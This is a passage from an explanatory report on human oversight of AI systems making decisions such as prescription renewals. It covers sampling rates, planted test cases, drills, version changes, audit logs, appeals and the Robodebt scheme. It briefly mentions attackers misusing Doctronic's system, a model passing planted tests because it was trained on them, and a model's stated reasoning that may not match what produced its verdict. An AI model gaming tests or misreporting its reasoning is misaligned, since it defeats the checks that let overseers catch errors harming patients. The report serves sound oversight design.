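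The first 100 patients in another Utah pilot provide even less evidence. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes Nolla Health's system, which issues first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 500 daily after they are issued, and then reviews a weekly sample. A smaller test is reasonable because the system can choose only from approved topical treatments, and a wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong blood thinner.

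A pass mark has to account for chance. Legion's first test allows up to four disagreements in 250 cases, so a system with which physicians disagreed 3% of the time in the long run would still pass about once in eight attempts. This is one reason to test again on the next 1,000 cases.

The trigger for demoting a model also has to allow for luck. Suppose an institution tolerates three minor errors per 1,000 cases. A model that averages three will make seven or more in about one of every 30 batches of 1,000 cases. If the institution set the trigger at four, it would keep demoting a model that hadn't changed. At seven, false alarms are rare, and a doubling of the error rate will usually show within a few batches. For a serious error, such as renewing a blood thinner for someone who reported bleeding, one case should be enough to demote the model.

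### How long sampling takes to find an error

Sampling finds rare errors slowly. If one case in 1,000 is wrong and reviewers read 10% of cases, about 10,000 cases pass on average before the first error enters the sample, and about ten of them are wrong. With a 5% sample, the average is 20,000 cases. If reviewers recognize only 70% of the errors they read, the average number of cases before they catch one is more than 40% higher at either sampling rate.

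Sampling is much better at finding sudden, large failures than small ones. If a faulty update makes 5% of verdicts wrong, an error enters a 10% sample after about 200 cases. An institution that relies on sampling will therefore probably notice a broken model quickly but a slightly faulty one only after months. It can improve its chances of catching errors by sampling the riskiest cases more heavily.

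### Planted cases

Planted errors are useful for testing reviewers, and they can also reveal a model's rare errors sooner than sampling does. A *planted case* is an invented case with a known right answer. It goes through the live process, but the final action is blocked.

In its policy memo, for example, Utah says the AI should ask anyone renewing a clot-preventing drug about bleeding, recent use of ibuprofen or similar painkillers, and planned surgery, and pass the case to a physician if any answer is yes. A tester could pose as a patient who mentions dark stools (a sign of internal bleeding) halfway through an answer about something else. By the rule of three, 60 such conversations without a failure would suggest that the AI misses this sign less than 5% of the time. Random sampling might take years to produce 60 real examples.

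Planted cases should include some that are unusual but legitimate, or staff will learn that anything odd is a test and refuse it. The people who write the cases should keep them from the model's developers, because a model trained on them will pass the test without having improved more generally. The writers should also keep adding new cases.

Some planted cases should imitate an attacker. Outside testers who tried to misuse Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, according to the state's three-month update. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. That judgment is relevant to ordinary errors, but it doesn't address people who try to obtain drugs dishonestly.

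### Drills

A planted case tests whether the process catches an error. A drill tests what happens after an error gets through. The organizer announces that the model has been wrong in some specific way and times the response. For a renewal service, the announcement might be that for two weeks the AI has ignored patients' reports of bleeding. Staff then have to:

1. stop further renewals of the affected drugs without shutting down the rest
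2. list every patient who received one
3. reach those patients and their pharmacies
4. handle new requests without the AI

Withdrawing a model's authority often exposes a staff shortage that nobody noticed when the model gained it. Suppose the service renews 2,000 prescriptions a day and a physician needs five minutes to review one. Reviewing every prescription before renewal would take about 167 hours a day, or 25 physicians with 6.7 productive hours each. If the company had kept only three physicians because it was sampling 10% of cases, it would have to turn most patients away or leave the faulty model running. Managers in that position will be tempted to decide that the fault is minor.

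An institution can prepare for this by keeping a list of trained people it can call on, or by deciding beforehand which cases it will handle first. It should also run the manual process for a day now and then, because staff who never decide cases forget how.

### When the model changes

Results from one version of a model are only partial evidence about the next. An update may correct a hundred errors and introduce ten that nobody has seen before. Changes to the instructions, the score threshold or the list of permitted cases can have the same effect, even if the model is not updated.

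Doctronic has already described such a change. After physicians found 31% of the escalations overly cautious, its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be right for patients, but the 91% agreement rate doesn't cover the cases it would newly approve, which the AI had considered doubtful. In a commentary that TechTarget quotes, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns that once an institution has accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with much less scrutiny than the original received.

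The easiest test is to run the new version on stored cases and compare its verdicts with the old version's. If the two differ on 60 of 5,000 cases, people need to read only those 60 to see whether the update made things better or worse overall. This test doesn't find errors that both versions make, and it can't show how a chatbot's new questions would change patients' answers. If a small change passes, the institution might spend a week or two reviewing every act after it happens. If the underlying model is new, the institution should normally go back to reviewing each act before it happens.

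None of this works if a vendor can replace the model without telling anyone. The contract should require notice of every change and let the institution keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

### Logs that an outsider can follow

To correct a fault, the institution has to find the cases it affected. The log for each case should therefore contain:

- the information that the model received, in the form in which it received it
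- the model's version, instructions and threshold
- its verdict and the time
- what any reviewer saw, decided and changed
- the rule or person that authorized the act
- the act itself and any later correction

The Doctronic agreement requires a log of "every decision point" in the system. A model's account of its reasoning can be useful in such a log, but it may not describe what produced the verdict. The stored inputs are more reliable, because an investigator can change one of them, run the same version of the model again and see whether the verdict changes.

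The institution can test its logs by giving 20 of them to someone outside the team and asking why each act happened. The government's first record in the humanities grants case would have failed this test because it left out ChatGPT. The outsider should also start from a fault and try to find every case it affected.

### Correcting an act after it has happened

The person affected is often the first to know that a verdict was wrong, so the institution should tell them about the act and make it easy to object. The notice must go through a channel that the act did not change, such as the old email address or the phone number already on file.

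While a challenge is open, the institution should generally suspend the act's effect. An agency should not collect a disputed debt, and it should keep paying a disputed benefit, perhaps with a time limit so that people can't collect for years on a hopeless challenge. Suspension isn't always safest, though, because suddenly stopping a heart medicine while its renewal is in question may be more dangerous than continuing it for a few days. Utah already has a fallback for patients the AI refuses. Its rules let a pharmacist supply up to 30 days of a non-controlled medicine the patient is already taking, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorization.

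After a successful appeal, staff should record why the verdict was wrong and search the logs for other verdicts that were wrong for the same reason. They should correct those without waiting for more appeals, because most people never appeal, as in Michigan.

A rise in the share of appeals that succeed can also trigger a return to reviewing the model's outputs before the institution acts on them. If the share rises from 10% to 40%, for example, something has probably changed, and the review should be restored while staff find out what. A low number of appeals is not good evidence that the model works, since people may not understand the notice or may lack the time and money to appeal.

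### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used an automated calculation rather than a learned model, kept operating for more than two years after it began losing appeals. From 2015, first as a pilot, the government compared the yearly income in people's tax records with the fortnightly income they had reported while claiming benefits. When someone did not supply payslips or other proof, the system spread their yearly income evenly across fortnights and demanded repayment of any benefits they seemed not to be entitled to based on those averages. Michigan's MiDAS made the same mistake by spreading quarterly wages evenly.

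Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask the employer for the real figures. Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old. Removing the investigation also made the scheme easier to expand. The government had been reviewing about 20,000 cases a year, and at its peak Robodebt started about that many in a week.

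When a federal judge approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$750 million of that. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Officials had warning from March 2017, when Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. Other decisions against the method followed. The government did not appeal them to the tribunal's higher level, which publishes its reasons. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the system kept sending the same kind of demand to other people. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal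 Court.

Carney objected to the method, so his objection applied to every debt calculated that way. An institution should have a rule that requires it, after such a ruling, either to appeal promptly or to stop using the method in all cases. A named official whose budget does not depend on the money coming in should have the power to stop it.

### Calculating the exposure

The damage that a faulty verdict can do before anyone notices is roughly:

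exposure = cases per day × error rate × days to detection × loss per error

Meta took 44 days to discover the flaw in its recovery tool, but disabled the tool on the day it found the flaw. In Robodebt, about 32 months passed between Carney's first ruling and the end of averaging. If an institution is slow to act on what it learns, the formula should count the days until the acts stop.

The formula can also help plan reviews. Suppose an agency decides 500 claims a day, each wrong verdict costs $2,000, and the agency discovers a fault when someone reads the first sampled error. The table compares a small, steady fault with a sudden failure after an update. The days to detection include the wait for an error to enter the sample and the average wait until someone reads it.

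| Review | 0.1% of verdicts wrong | 5% of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% sample, read monthly | $35,000 | $770,000 |
| 20% sample, read monthly | $25,000 | $760,000 |
| 10% sample, read weekly | $23,500 | $195,000 |
| 10% sample, read daily | $20,500 | $45,000 |

Doubling the sample doubles the reviewers' work and hardly reduces the loss from a sudden failure. Reading a portion of the original sample every day takes about the same staff time as reading it all once a month, and cuts that loss by 94%. Utah's agreement with Doctronic provides for monthly reviews in phase three. If the pilot gets that far, the state could ask physicians to read a few renewals every day instead.
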